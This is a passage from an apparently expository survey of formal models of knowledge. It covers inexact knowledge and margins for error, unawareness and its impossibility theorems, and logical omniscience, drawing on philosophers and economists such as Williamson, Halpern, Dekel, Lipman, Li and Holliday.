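Halpern uses the robot to reject the margin principle. A reading of 2 can come from 16 grains but not from 15, so if the robot knows how its sensor works, it can know that there are not 15 grains when there are 16. In the thermometer example, an agent at 5 degrees whose fix is {5, 6} knows that the temperature is not 4. Dutant proposes placing the margin around Magoo's estimate instead, so that if he estimates the height at i + 1 inches, he does not know that it is not i inches. This still prevents him from knowing the exact height, but it blocks the third step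 of Williamson's argument. Halpern also shows that Williamson's operator reappears in his own system, where it describes what an agent would report in every subjective state compatible with the facts.

Other philosophers object to different steps of the argument. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, considers cases in which the quantity could not easily have been different. If the tree has the same height in every situation similar to the actual one, the thought that Magoo might easily have been wrong no longer supports a margin for error. *Mr. Magoo's mistake* (2008) argues that the key premise is ambiguous and, when properly stated, no longer supports the conclusion. Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, distinguish perceptual knowledge, which requires a margin, from reflective knowledge, which allows introspection. Dutant objects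 that this makes the word "know" ambiguous.

### What the agent must know about her own perception

The repaired model assumes that the agent knows how her perceptions arise. She can infer from the fix {4, 5} that the temperature is 4 or 5 only because she knows which temperatures make the column look that way. A standard way to relax such assumptions in economics is to enlarge the state space. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes that the model assumes agents know the state space and everyone's partition, and it uses this method to deal with doubts about that assumption.

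Suppose, for instance, that tired eyes could make 3, 4, 5 or 6 degrees look like "4 or 5", and the agent doesn't know whether her eyes are tired. Each state must now record the temperature, the look of the column and whether her eyes are tired. The cell for that look contains six states, two with rested eyes and four with tired ones, so she knows only that the temperature is between 3 and 6. Her information still forms a partition, but a less informative one. Hammond prepares for such changes by keeping pairs that cannot currently occur, such as 9 degrees with the fix {4, 5}, in a separate cell that the agent knows to be impossible. A heavy cold makes some formerly impossible pairs possible by dulling a coffee drinker's taste. But the method only works for doubts that someone can list in advance.

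The assumption that the agent can identify her own perception exactly is harder to defend. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson calls a condition *luminous* if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that she is, and he argues that hardly any conditions are luminous. His main example is someone who feels cold at dawn and no longer does by noon, but who warms up so gradually that she notices no change from one moment to the next. Just before the feeling ends, she may still believe, correctly, that she feels cold. But a moment later she would have almost the same grounds for this belief, and it would be false. So in those last moments she feels cold without being able to know it. In *Luminous Margins* (2004), Weatherson replies that Williamson uses the wrong rule for when a belief is safe from error, and that the right one may leave room for luminous states.

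If Williamson is right, the problem with the thermometer also arises for the agent's knowledge of her own fix. Suppose she can't tell each fix from its neighbours. When her fix is {4, 5}, it might for all she knows be {3, 4} or {5, 6}, so the most she knows is that the temperature is between 3 and 6. If her fix were {5, 6}, she would consider 7 possible and so wouldn't know that the temperature is between 3 and 6. So when her fix is {4, 5}, she knows that the temperature is in this range but doesn't know that she knows it.

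Defenders can extend the states again by adding how the agent's perception seems to the agent. Dutant does this with estimates of estimates. If Magoo estimates the tree at 100 inches, he knows that it is not 98. But if he can misjudge his own estimate by an inch, then for all he can tell he estimated 99, and with that estimate he would not know that it is not 98. He knows that he knows only if his estimate of his estimate is exact. Halpern's model is the special case in which it is always exact. Dutant thinks that estimates of estimates may become exact at some level, because a single mental state could be both an estimate and the estimate of that estimate, leaving no room for error between them.

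Halpern avoids the regress by defining the subjective part of a state to include everything about the agent that determines what she reports. If the robot misreads its sensor and takes a 2 for a 1, the state can record that it took the reading to be 1. A partition of this kind always exists, because two situations that leave the agent in the same internal condition can't lead her to different reports. But under this partition she counts as knowing everything that follows from her internal condition, even though she may be unable to draw those conclusions if she can't tell which condition she is in.

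In *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, Williamson acknowledges that defenders can answer a simple model with a more complicated one, and he looks for an argument that still works when detail is added. He imagines an observer looking at an unmarked clock face with one hand. A state may include the hand's position and anything else, such as how the clock looks to her. He requires only that the whole model be symmetrical, so that every state has a rotated copy in which the hand and everything relevant to her knowledge have turned by the same angle.

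Suppose she can never rule out the copy that has turned by one degree. If possibility were transitive, she could not rule out the copy that had turned by two degrees, or by three, and so on around the dial, so she would know nothing about where the hand was pointing. But she does know something about where it is pointing, so possibility is not transitive and positive introspection fails.

This argument does not apply to Hammond's pairs, because the agent can rule out every shifted copy. In the thermometer example, shifting (5, {4, 5}) by one degree gives (6, {5, 6}), which lies in a different cell. The two sides therefore disagree about whether she can rule out a small change that affects the world and her perception together. Dutant supports the defenders here, objecting that Williamson's principle treats Magoo as if he could learn about his own estimate only through the tree. On this principle,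 the tree might be 100 inches tall, and if it were, he might estimate it at 100, so for all he knows, his estimate is 100. This is a poor inference if he is directly aware that his estimate is 99. But direct awareness need not be exact, so Dutant rejects Halpern's model as well as Williamson's. Philosophers have not settled this disagreement, and *Knowledge from Probability* (2021) offers two definitions of knowledge, one for each side.

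### Messages with blurred boundaries

*Vague Knowledge* (Xiao, December 2025; revised January 2026) leaves the states as they are and examines what an agent with overlapping information can learn and say. It replaces the partition with an indistinguishability relation that need not be transitive, and calls the resulting information *vague knowledge*.

Xiao first proves that vague knowledge is still informative, because it distinguishes some states from others. At 5 degrees, the thermometer agent can rule out temperatures below 4 and above 6. Xiao then proves that only messages with blurred boundaries can express such knowledge faithfully, that is, with all the distinctions the agent can make and no others. Suppose she uses "cool" for 5 degrees and below and "warm" for 6 and above. Her words then separate 5 from 6, which she can't tell apart. Moving the boundary only shifts the problem to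 another pair of neighbours. Using a single word for all temperatures would solve it, but would no longer separate 1 from 9, which she can tell apart.

A blurred message has two boundaries, an inner one around the states it definitely covers and an outer one around those it might cover. "About 5", for example, could definitely cover 5 and possibly cover 4 and 6. Xiao's result has one exception. If the agent can tell a state apart from every other, it can name that state with a sharp message. Xiao thinks these results are one reason people rely so much on ordinary language and qualitative reasoning.

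The argument for blurred messages depends on treating the states as temperatures alone. With Hammond's pairs, the agent could say "it looks like 4 or 5", which describes her fix sharply. In *Why is Language Vague?*, the economist Barton Lipman (2025) makes the general point that someone who observes a quantity inexactly should treat the signal she receives as the state and divide the possible signals sharply among her words. He proves that if speaker and listener want the same thing, no vague language can outperform the best precise one. He models vagueness as a random choice between rules for using words, each of which gives every word a definite meaning. The payoff from a random choice is an average of the payoffs from the separate rules, so it can't exceed the payoff from the best rule.

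In one of his examples, a listener has to pick out a stranger from three people at an airport. The speaker knows the stranger's height but has only two words to describe it. The listener can see who is taller than whom but not anyone's exact height. If heights are evenly spread, the best language uses one word for heights below the median and the other for heights above it. The listener picks the shortest person on hearing the first word and the tallest on hearing the second, and is right 58 percent of the time.

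Vague words seem obviously useful to Lipman, so he concludes that the standard models leave something out, not that people should stop using such words. He suggests that people "have a vague view of the world" rather than precise information that they express vaguely, and he knows of no model that captures this. Xiao's relation captures only part of it, because the possibility sets it produces are precise. At 5 degrees the agent considers 4, 5 and 6 possible and definitely excludes 7, but someone squinting at a real thermometer could hardly say exactly which temperatures she can rule out.

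## Can a state space represent a possibility the agent has never thought of?

Adding detail to the states can restore a partition, but only if someone thinks of the detail, and the agent may not have. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) uses an example from the economist Oliver Hart, who planned to build a house and never considered that city regulations might rule out the driveway he wanted. Hart was *unaware* of this possibility, rather than unsure about it. A more cautious builder who had wondered about the regulations but not looked them up wouldn't have known about the problem either, but he would have known that he didn't know, so he could have asked the city or added a clause to his contract.

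Dekel and colleagues distinguish never having thought of a possibility from not understanding a word. A doctor in the 1940s was unaware of AIDS because she had not foreseen such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know what the word meant.

Hart did not know about the problem and did not know that he did not know, so negative introspection failed. It also fails for the ozone agent, which is why economists hoped non-partitional information could represent unawareness.

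### Watson and the quiet night

Dekel and colleagues test this idea on an extended version of the Sherlock Holmes story. A human intruder would have made the dog bark, and a canine intruder would have made the cat howl. There are three states: a human intruder (a), a canine intruder (b) and no intruder (c). As before, Watson draws the right conclusion from a noise but none from silence. So:

P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b}, P(c) = {a, b, c}

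At c, Watson seems to be unaware of the possibility of a human intruder, the event {a}. His knowledge of it fails at every level:

- He knows {a} only at a, so ¬K({a}) = {b, c}.
- K({b, c}) = {b}, so he fails to know that he does not know {a} at the states {a, c}.
- K({a, c}) = {a}, so the next level gives {b, c} again, and the two sets alternate from there on.

Only c belongs to all of these sets. If we define U(E), the event that the agent is unaware of E, as the set of states where he lacks knowledge of E at every level, then U({a}) = {c}, as it should be.

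The problem arises in what Watson knows about his own unawareness, which is the event {c}. None of his possibility sets lies inside {c}, so K({c}) = ∅ and ¬K({c}) = Ω. Since K(Ω) = Ω, he knows at every state that he does not know {c}. That is knowledge about {c}, so U({c}) = ∅. At c, then, he is unaware of a human intruder but aware that he is unaware of one. Watson could reasonably suspect that he has missed something, but he can't be unaware of a possibility while having that exact possibility in mind.

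### The impossibility theorem

Dekel and colleagues prove that no definition of U will solve the problem. They leave U undefined and require only that it satisfy three axioms for every event E.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)) | If he is unaware of E, he does not know E and does not know that he does not know it. |
| KU introspection | K(U(E)) = ∅ | He never knows that he is unaware of E. |
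| AU introspection | U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) | If he is unaware of E, he is unaware of being unaware of it. |

KU introspection is the principle that an agent never knows it is unaware of an event E. Because knowledge is true, an agent that knew this would have to be unaware of E. But knowing it would bring E to mind, so the agent would be aware of E after all.

The proof takes four steps.

1. By AU introspection, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
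2. Plausibility applies to every event, including U(E). Its second half gives U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))).
3. By KU introspection, K(U(E)) = ∅, so ¬K(U(E)) = Ω. The right-hand side of step 2 is therefore ¬K(Ω).
4. Together, these steps give U(E) ⊆ ¬K(Ω). Whoever is unaware of anything does not know Ω, the event that holds in every state.

By step 4, an agent who is unaware of an event E does not know Ω. Necessitation requires that K(Ω) = Ω, so ¬K(Ω) is empty. U(E) is therefore empty too, and the agent is never unaware of anything. Monotonicity alone causes a problem almost as serious. Every event F lies inside Ω, so an agent who knows F also knows Ω. An agent who is unaware of even one event therefore does not know any event.

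K has both properties under every possibility correspondence, so the theorem rules out non-partitional models of unawareness as well as partitional ones. Watson's example satisfies plausibility and KU introspection but violates only AU introspection.

One could still give up possibility correspondences and choose an operator K that violates both necessitation and monotonicity. Dekel and colleagues construct such an operator on Watson's three states, and it satisfies all three axioms, but its results are strange. At c, Watson knows {a, c}, the event that there was no canine intruder, but he does not know Ω. He is also aware of {a}, the event that there was a human intruder, so he should at least know that if there was a human intruder, then there was a human intruder. That statement is true in every state, so knowing it means knowing Ω.

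They turn this complaint into a fourth requirement, *weak necessitation*, which says that anyone who is aware of some event knows Ω. Their second theorem then follows. By step 4, someone who is unaware of even one event does not know Ω. By weak necessitation, he is then unaware of every event, and by plausibility, he knows nothing.

Salvatore Modica and Rustichini had reached a similar negative conclusion in *Awareness and Partitional Information Structures* (1994), but from stronger assumptions. They defined an agent as unaware of an event when he does not know it and does not know that he does not know it, so U(E) equals ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). They also required *symmetry*, meaning that an agent is unaware of an event exactly when he is unaware of its negation.

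Watson's example violates symmetry under their definition. At c, he does not know that there was an intruder, {a, b}, and he does not know that he does not know it, so he counts as unaware of {a, b}. But he knows that he does not know the negation, {c}, so he counts as aware of {c}. Dekel and colleagues attribute this to the definition stopping at two levels. At the third level, Watson knows that he does not know that he does not know {a, b}. If unawareness requires ignorance at every level, he is aware of both events, and symmetry holds throughout the example. The 1998 theorem needs neither symmetry nor the two-level definition. Nor does it need nondelusion, on which the earlier proof relied heavily.

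### Must the axioms hold in every state?

The theorem assumes that the three axioms hold in every state of the model. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, think this assumption is too strong. They call a state *real* if it represents a situation that the modeller wants to describe. Other states only specify what the agent knows. For example, a modeller may care only about what an agent believes when a coin has landed heads, but she still needs a state in which it lands tails to represent the agent's ignorance of the outcome. Similarly, a model of rational players who doubt each other's rationality must include states in which players are irrational, though nobody takes these states as predictions.

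To show that the theorem fails if the axioms hold only at real states, they give a counterexample with the same possibility correspondence as Watson's. Let c be the only real state. Stipulate that Watson is unaware of {a} and {a, c} at the states a and c, and that he is otherwise aware of everything. The axioms hold at c:

- He does not know {a} or {a, c} there, and he does not know that he does not know them.
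- His unawareness is the event {a, c}. He knows that event only at a, so at c he does not know that he is unaware.
- Since {a, c} is one of the two events he is unaware of, he is also unaware of being unaware.

Necessitation and monotonicity hold as well.

The axioms do fail at a, where Watson knows that there is a human intruder yet counts as unaware of the possibility. Fritz and Lederman reply that a does not describe anything that happens and only helps to specify what he knows at c. They also argue that the axioms require such a state if they hold at c. AU introspection and plausibility imply that, at c, Watson does not know that he does not know that he is unaware. He must therefore consider possible a state in which he knows that he is unaware, and KU introspection fails there.

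This answers the theorem as stated, but the modeller can no longer use the same model to describe what Watson would think if the dog barked.

Fritz and Lederman also concede that a different theorem would rule out unawareness even if its axioms hold only at a single real state. The theorem assumes half of symmetry (whoever is aware of the negation of an event is aware of the event) and that whoever is aware of a conjunction is aware of both its parts. Suppose an agent is aware of an event E. Since E = E ∩ Ω, she is aware of Ω. Ω is the negation of ∅, so she is aware of ∅. Since ∅ = ∅ ∩ F for any event F, she is aware of every event.

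Their way out is to deny the principle about conjunctions for two of three meanings of "aware":

- *Attending* to something means having it in mind at the moment.
- *Conceiving* of something means having the concepts needed to think about it.
- *Processing* a sentence means being able to work out its meaning or whether it is true.

Hart could have conceived of driveway regulations but did not attend to them. The principle about conjunctions is plausible for processing, so standard state spaces may well be unable to represent that kind of awareness. The principle is less plausible for the other two kinds, because an event has no unique parts. "There is a sheep and there is no sheep" and "there is a black hole and there is no black hole" are both true in no state, so both express the event ∅. Someone who has never heard of black holes can conceive of this event by thinking about sheep, without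 having the concept of a black hole.

They also doubt plausibility if awareness means attention, because plausibility implies that people are aware of whatever they know. Most people know that there are more than four stars in the universe but hardly ever attend to that fact.

### Giving up the knowledge of tautologies

In *On the state-space model of unawareness* (2023), Alex Rathke instead tries to keep a single state space by giving up necessitation. Rathke argues that unawareness violates necessitation anyway, so nobody can use necessitation to refute a model of unawareness. But Rathke derives necessitation from negative introspection, and then infers that necessitation fails whenever negative introspection does. That doesn't follow, because in the Watson example negative introspection fails at c, but necessitation still holds, since K(Ω) = Ω.

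Rathke (2024), in *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*, gives up necessitation directly. The paper allows P(ω) to be empty, which represents a state that the agent can't connect with any possibility. Under the usual definition, the agent would know every event at such a state, because the empty set is a subset of every event. Rathke therefore adds the condition that the agent knows E only if P(ω) is not empty. If P(c) = ∅, Watson does not know Ω at c, and the contradiction disappears. But he also knows nothing else at c and is unaware of every event, which is the extreme case that the 1998 theorem allows. If P(c) = Ω, as in the original example, he is unaware of only some events, but AU introspection still fails.

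Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, keeps only truth and monotonicity, and asks whether an agent who does not know Ω could find this out. By truth, she can know ¬K(Ω) only at states in ¬K(Ω). By monotonicity, anyone who knows anything knows Ω, so she can know ¬K(Ω) only at states in K(Ω). No state is in both sets, so K(¬K(Ω)) = ∅. She may learn something new and realise that she did not know everything before, but she can't tell in the same way that something is still missing.

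Rathke concludes that an agent can never know whether she knows everything. The proof establishes only half of this, because an agent with positive introspection who knows Ω also knows that she knows it. Rathke also accepts that ¬K(Ω) ⊆ ¬K(E) for every event E, so wherever the agent fails to know Ω, she again knows nothing. This does not fit Hart, who knew a great deal about his house even though he did not think of the regulations.

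### Separating the agent's view from the modeller's

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions. The first, which they call *real states*, is that every statement is either true or false in every state. (Fritz and Lederman use the term differently.) The second, *event sufficiency*, is that if two statements are true in exactly the same states, the agent knows both or neither, and is aware of both or neither. They suggest dropping the real-states assumption. In a standard model, the modeller and the agent describe the world with the same states. But if Watson has not thought of human intruders, the states he has in mind should contain no information about them.

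The oldest of the richer models keeps the first assumption and drops the second. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced it in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1988), partly to avoid logical omniscience. In Halpern and Rêgo's summary (*Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, 2018), each state has an *awareness set*, a list of the sentences the agent is aware of there. *Implicit* knowledge is knowledge in the standard sense. The agent *explicitly* knows a sentence if she implicitly knows it and it is on her list.

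Let Watson's implicit knowledge be what Holmes would infer, so that each state forms its own cell. At c, Watson's list contains sentences about the missing horse but none that mention intruders. Because the dog was silent, he implicitly knows that there was no human intruder, but he does not know it explicitly. The sentences "a horse is missing" and "there either was or was not a human intruder" are both true in all three states, but he explicitly knows only the first. So event sufficiency fails, as do necessitation and monotonicity for explicit knowledge.

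The lists can be arbitrary, but all three axioms hold if each list contains exactly the sentences whose basic terms the agent is aware of. For example, "Watson is unaware that there was a human intruder" mentions a human intruder, so it is not on Watson's list. He is therefore unaware that he is unaware, and can't explicitly know it.

This definition can count too much as explicit knowledge. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) gives the example of a geometry exam that asks whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. The proof needs the rule that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles. One student has learned the rule but isn't aware of it during the exam. She implicitly knows the answer, because implicit knowledge includes every consequence of what she has learned. She is also aware of the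 answer, because the question mentions it. So she counts as knowing it explicitly, even though she can't work it out.

Their remedy is to treat states that differ only in things the student is unaware of as indistinguishable to her. She can't tell the actual state from one in which a needed intermediate step is false. In that second state, she can't rule out a third in which the angle is not 30 degrees. She explicitly knows something only if it is true in every state she can reach by such a chain, so she does not explicitly know the answer.

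### Several state spaces

The economists' models do not use lists of sentences. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) uses several state spaces, ordered by how much their states can describe. *Projections* link each richer space to the poorer ones by removing detail. The states an agent considers possible may lie in a poorer space than the true state does.

Modeling Watson requires two state spaces. The richer one is S = {a, b, c}, and the poorer one contains a single state t, which leaves out intruders, so a, b and c all project to t. At a and b, Watson still considers only the true state possible, but at c he considers only t possible.

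The negation of an event that concerns intruders is its complement within S. So the negation of {a} is {b, c}, and t belongs to neither. The calculation that caused trouble earlier now goes differently:

- As before, K({a}) = {a}, ¬K({a}) = {b, c} and K({b, c}) = {b}. He lacks both levels of knowledge only at c, so U({a}) = {c}.
- As before, K({c}) is empty, and its negation is S.
- But K(S) is now {a, b}, because at c he considers t possible, and t is not in S. He lacks both levels of knowledge of {c} at c, so U({c}) = {c}.

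Watson is therefore unaware of being unaware, as AU introspection requires. He can still know things at c. For example, if the states also specified whether a horse was missing, the poorer space would have two states, and he could know which of them was right.

Heifetz and colleagues prove that all three axioms hold in their model, along with symmetry, weak necessitation, monotonicity, truth and positive introspection. Necessitation holds for the union of all the spaces but can fail for a single space, as it does here for S. Negative introspection holds for events the agent is aware of.

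At c, Watson has no mistaken beliefs about the night, even though he considers only t possible and t is not the true state. His picture of the night is only less detailed, because t is an incomplete description of c and contains nothing false. If all the states belonged to one ordinary space, he would be deluded.

The difference matters for betting. In their example, a firm is worth 100, an innovation would raise its value by 10, and a lawsuit would lower it by 10. The buyer is aware only of the innovation, and the owner only of the lawsuit. At a price of 100, the buyer expects the firm to be worth 100 or 110, while the owner expects it to be worth 90 or 100. Each also thinks that the other values the firm at exactly 100 and so has no objection to trading. Both strictly prefer to trade, and it is common knowledge that both are willing.

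A person counts as willing to trade only if she would not lose in any state she considers possible. In a standard model without delusion, common knowledge that both are willing would mean that the firm was worth exactly 100 in every relevant state, so neither could hope to gain. Unawareness makes the trade possible without any false beliefs about the firm.

### Questions the agent has not asked

Li (2008), in *Information Structures with Unawareness*, builds the states from yes-or-no questions. A full state answers every question. The agent receives factual information about which full states are possible and awareness information about which questions exist. The modeller finds the states as the agent sees them by removing the questions the agent is unaware of.

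Li's version of the Watson story has a single question, whether there was an intruder. The dog's behaviour settles the answer, so Watson's factual information forms a partition. But on the quiet night he is unaware of the question, so the modeller removes it from his state space. This leaves one empty state, and Watson can conclude nothing. If someone then asks him whether there could have been an intruder, the question returns to his state space. Hearing it is enough for him to realise, from the silence he had already noticed, that there was no intruder.

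When the factual and awareness information together form a partition, Li's model satisfies all three axioms. For each event, the agent either is unaware of it or knows whether she knows it. Necessitation and monotonicity hold in restricted forms: if she is aware of a tautology or a consequence of what she knows, she knows it. Isaac Newton, for example, did not know the theory of general relativity because he was unaware of it. Step 4 of the impossibility proof still holds, but only for the space the event belongs to. Watson does not know the tautology that there was or was not an intruder, but he can still know about other matters.

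Li also uses the model to separate unawareness from zero probability. Charlie sometimes loses his hearing and can't tell whether it is raining, but he is unaware of this condition. He is therefore unaware of the events "it is raining and I have a hearing problem" and "it is raining and I have no hearing problem", yet he can give rain a positive probability. If he were aware of both events and gave each a probability of zero, he would have to give rain zero as well. The two cases also differ when someone tells him that he could have a hearing problem. If he was unaware of the possibility, he can now give it any probability, but if he had already considered it and given it zero, he learns nothing new from the remark.

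### Partial states

Li, and Heifetz and colleagues, both arrive at Modica and Rustichini's equation, in which being unaware of something means not knowing it and not knowing that one does not know it. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, objects that this equation misdescribes overconfident people. Suppose an investor believes he knows that a firm is profitable, but the firm is hiding its losses through fraud. He does not know that it is profitable, because it isn't, and he does not know that he lacks this knowledge, because he believes he has it. The equation therefore implies that he is unaware of the possibility that the firm is profitable, even though he is thinking about it. He may instead be unaware of the possibility of such a sophisticated fraud.

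Holliday therefore describes awareness separately from knowledge. The model contains partial possibilities, which more specific ones refine, and it specifies which possibilities the agent is aware of in each situation. To be aware of an event, the agent must be able to apply it to every possibility she is aware of. If one of these possibilities leaves the event open, she must also be aware of the least specific refinements that settle it, both where the event holds and where it does not.

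In Watson's case, let m be a partial possibility that leaves open whether anyone intruded, and let a, b and c be its refinements. At c he is aware only of m. To be aware of {a}, he would also have to be aware of a, where the event holds, and of b and c, where it does not. So he is unaware of {a} and, for the same reason, of {c}. But he is aware of Ω, because m belongs to it.

This lets Watson keep his original knowledge. At c he still knows that he does not know {c}, although he is now unaware of {c}. That violates plausibility, which Holliday weakens to escape the theorem. The violation is less odd than it looks, because Watson never knows {c}, so the event that he does not know it is Ω. The sentence "it is raining or it is not raining" also expresses Ω, and Watson understands that sentence. Fritz and Lederman's reply about sheep and black holes relies on the same distinction between an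 event and the sentences that express it.

| Model | Treatment of the three axioms | Necessitation and monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fritz and Lederman | All three can hold at real states | Both hold |
| Fagin and Halpern, with awareness fixed by basic terms | Keeps all three for explicit knowledge | Both fail for explicit knowledge |
| Heifetz and colleagues | Keeps all three | Monotonicity holds; necessitation holds for the union of the spaces |
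| Li | Keeps all three if information forms a partition | Both hold for events the agent is aware of |
| Holliday | Weakens plausibility, can keep the other two | Both hold |

### Knowing that there is something one has missed

Under KU introspection, an agent never knows of a specific event that she is unaware of it, but the principle allows her to know that there is some such event. For example, a family doctor who sends a patient to a cancer specialist expects the specialist to be aware of treatments the doctor has never thought of. The doctor can't name these treatments, because she would have to be aware of them to do so.

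Fagin and Halpern's original language can't express that an agent knows she is unaware of something, because it can only mention particular sentences. Halpern and Rêgo add variables that stand for sentences, and the quantifiers "for every" and "there is". With A for awareness and X for explicit knowledge, the formula X(∃x ¬A(x)) means that the agent explicitly knows that there is a sentence she is unaware of. Moving ∃x to the front, as in ∃x X(¬A(x)), would change the meaning to "there is a particular sentence that she explicitly knows she is unaware of".

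In their example, an investor and a broker both know that the stock market is likely to rise, but only the broker is aware that Amazon is about to announce a huge increase in earnings. The investor's awareness set lacks the sentence about Amazon but contains "there is something that the broker is aware of and I am not". That sentence is true in the only state he considers possible, so he explicitly knows it. He therefore has a reason to let the broker manage his money, although he can't say what the broker is aware of.

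The variables stand only for sentences that do not contain "for every" or "there is". Otherwise, checking whether a sentence holds for every x could require checking that same sentence first. With this added expressive power, no algorithm can decide for every formula whether it holds in all models of this kind.

Fritz and Lederman obtain the same kind of knowledge in a single state space. Their example has four states, of which only state 1 is real. At state 1 the agent considers all four possible, while at each of the others she would know which state she was in. Her concepts also vary by state. At state 1 they do not distinguish 2, 3 and 4 from one another. At state 2 they do not distinguish 3 from 4, at state 3 they do not distinguish 2 from 4, and at state 4 they do not distinguish 2 from 3. At each state, she is unaware of any event that includes one state but excludes another that her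 concepts do not distinguish from it.

In every state she is unaware of some event, so at state 1 she knows that she is unaware of something. But there is no single event that she is unaware of in all four states. She is aware of {2} at state 2, for example, and of {2, 3} at state 4. So at state 1 she does not know, of any particular event, that she is unaware of it.

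## What if the agent cannot work out everything its information implies?

An agent can be aware of a question, have all the information needed to answer it, and still not know the answer. Most people who see the number 8,633 don't know that it is 89 times 97, even though they know how to multiply. They could find out by doing arithmetic, without learning anything new about the world.

No possibility correspondence can represent an agent who doesn't know that 8,633 is 89 times 97. This is true in every state, so by necessitation every agent always knows it. Giving up introspection doesn't help, because necessitation holds for any possibility correspondence P, so the ozone agent and the thermometer agent know the factorization too.

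The problem extends to ordinary facts. Suppose a safe has a two-digit code, giving 100 states, and the agent finds a truthful note that reads "The code is the larger prime factor of 8,633." The note is true only in state 97. In the model, she therefore considers only that state possible and knows the code, although a real person would first have to factor the number. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* points out that such conclusions hold regardless of the agent's memory or the time she has to reason.

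Treating knowledge as provability doesn't explain how an agent can fail to know a number's factorization, because a proof of the factorization exists whether or not she has found it. An awareness set can leave the factorization out, but she becomes aware of it as soon as someone asks her about it.

### Impossible worlds

One way to model an agent that misses some of what its information implies is to add states in which mathematical falsehoods are true. In *Impossible Possible Worlds Vindicated* (1975), Hintikka argued that a model built from states must either make the agent logically omniscient or include some inconsistent states. Veikko Rantala later formalized this approach.

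Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, describe an impossible world by listing the sentences that count as true there, and the list need not obey any laws of logic. The agent knows a sentence if it is true in every world she considers possible, including the impossible ones. Suppose she considers two worlds possible: the real world, and an impossible world whose list contains "8,633 is prime" but not "8,633 = 89 × 97". She then knows neither sentence. If "I do not know whether 8,633 is prime" counts as true in both worlds, she also knows that she does not know whether 8,633 is prime.

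It is hard to say what the second world is like. If 89 times 97 is 8,633 there, then 8,633 is not prime. If the product is some other number, multiplication works differently there, even though the agent knows how to multiply. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* makes a similar objection with a chess player who overlooks a checkmate in two moves. The player knew every relevant fact about the position but failed to put them together. He did not imagine a situation in which the opponent's bishop was unable to move.

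Halpern and Pucella reply that people don't inspect their worlds so closely. Someone who wonders which of k numbers are prime starts with 2^k combinations of answers, only one of which is possible. She then discards those that fail some simple test. Such a test might show that 3 is prime but could not settle the question for 2^24,036,583 − 1. For example, dividing 8,633 by the first 20 primes would not rule out the world in which it is prime, because its smallest factor, 89, is the 24th prime.

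### Knowledge as the output of a procedure

In 1994 Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed *algorithmic knowledge*, which defines what an agent knows by what she can compute. The agent has a procedure that takes a sentence and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". She knows the sentence exactly when the procedure returns "Yes". The procedure is *sound* if it returns "Yes" only for sentences true in every state she considers possible, and "No" only for sentences false in at least one of them.

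Suppose the agent's procedure tests whether a number is composite by dividing it by the first 20 primes. For "8,633 is composite" it returns "?", so she does not know this. For "8,633 is 89 times 97" it only has to multiply, and it returns "Yes". She therefore knows the factorization but not that the number is composite, even though this obviously follows. Monotonicity fails because checking a factorization takes less work than finding one.

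Algorithmic knowledge is most useful when the modeller knows which procedure the agent uses. In a standard model of computer security, an attacker can take intercepted messages apart and decrypt them with keys he has, but can't break the encryption. His procedure searches for a way to extract a given message from what he has intercepted. If the search fails, he does not know that he has the message.

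### Deriving the states from choices

Logical omniscience also distorts predictions about what people choose. Suppose someone can choose between $100 and a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1, and contains $200 otherwise. If the digit is not 1, the box contains $200 in every consistent state, so the standard model treats it as a certain $200 and predicts that everyone will take it.

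Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, sees three difficulties with simply adding impossible worlds to the state space:

- Someone who can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits needs at least 100,000 states, although only one is really possible. She must then have preferences over every bet that can be defined on those states, which is a lot to expect of a person with limited reasoning.
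- Nothing justifies the choice of worlds, which may include one where 200 times 1 is not 200.
- The usual theory asks what she would prefer after learning any event. One such event might be that envelope a contains $10 more than b, b contains $10 more than c, and c contains $10 more than a.

Lipman therefore starts with the agent's preferences after each consistent set of messages and derives the states from them. In the safe example, "the code is 97" and "the code is the larger prime factor of 8,633" are logically equivalent, so the standard theory requires the agent to make the same choices after either message. Suppose she will bet on 97 after the first message but not after the second. Lipman then adds a state in which the second message is true and the first is false. If she always made the same choices after either message, she would count as recognising that they are equivalent, and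 they would need to have the same truth value in every state.

Like a utility function, these states represent the agent's choices and need not describe anything she imagines. This answers the complaint that impossible worlds are arbitrary, but only if her choices are known for enough different messages. Lipman concedes that it may not be possible to observe her choices for that many.

### Which model suits which kind of ignorance?

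Halpern and Pucella compare impossible worlds and algorithmic knowledge with two other approaches, awareness sets and a plain list of the sentences the agent knows. In general, all four are equally expressive. For any finite set of sentences, each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences. With impossible worlds, for example, the agent can consider only one world possible, where exactly those sentences are listed as true.

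Awareness models and impossible-worlds models may no longer be equivalent if the agent must consider at least one consistent world possible, and they differ more when probabilities are added. In an awareness model every world is consistent, so "8,633 is 89 times 97" has probability 1 even if the agent is unaware of it. An impossible-worlds model can give it a probability of 1/2. But in an impossible world, a sentence and its negation may both be true, or neither may be, so their probabilities need not add up to 1. The loosest impossible-worlds model only requires a sentence's probability to lie between 0 and 1.

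Even where the approaches are equally expressive, they suit different causes of ignorance:

| Why the agent does not know | Suitable model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| She lacks a concept | Awareness set | She cannot contemplate some possible outcomes of a war |
| She cannot compute the answer, and the modeller knows her method | Algorithmic knowledge | An attacker can decrypt only with keys he has |
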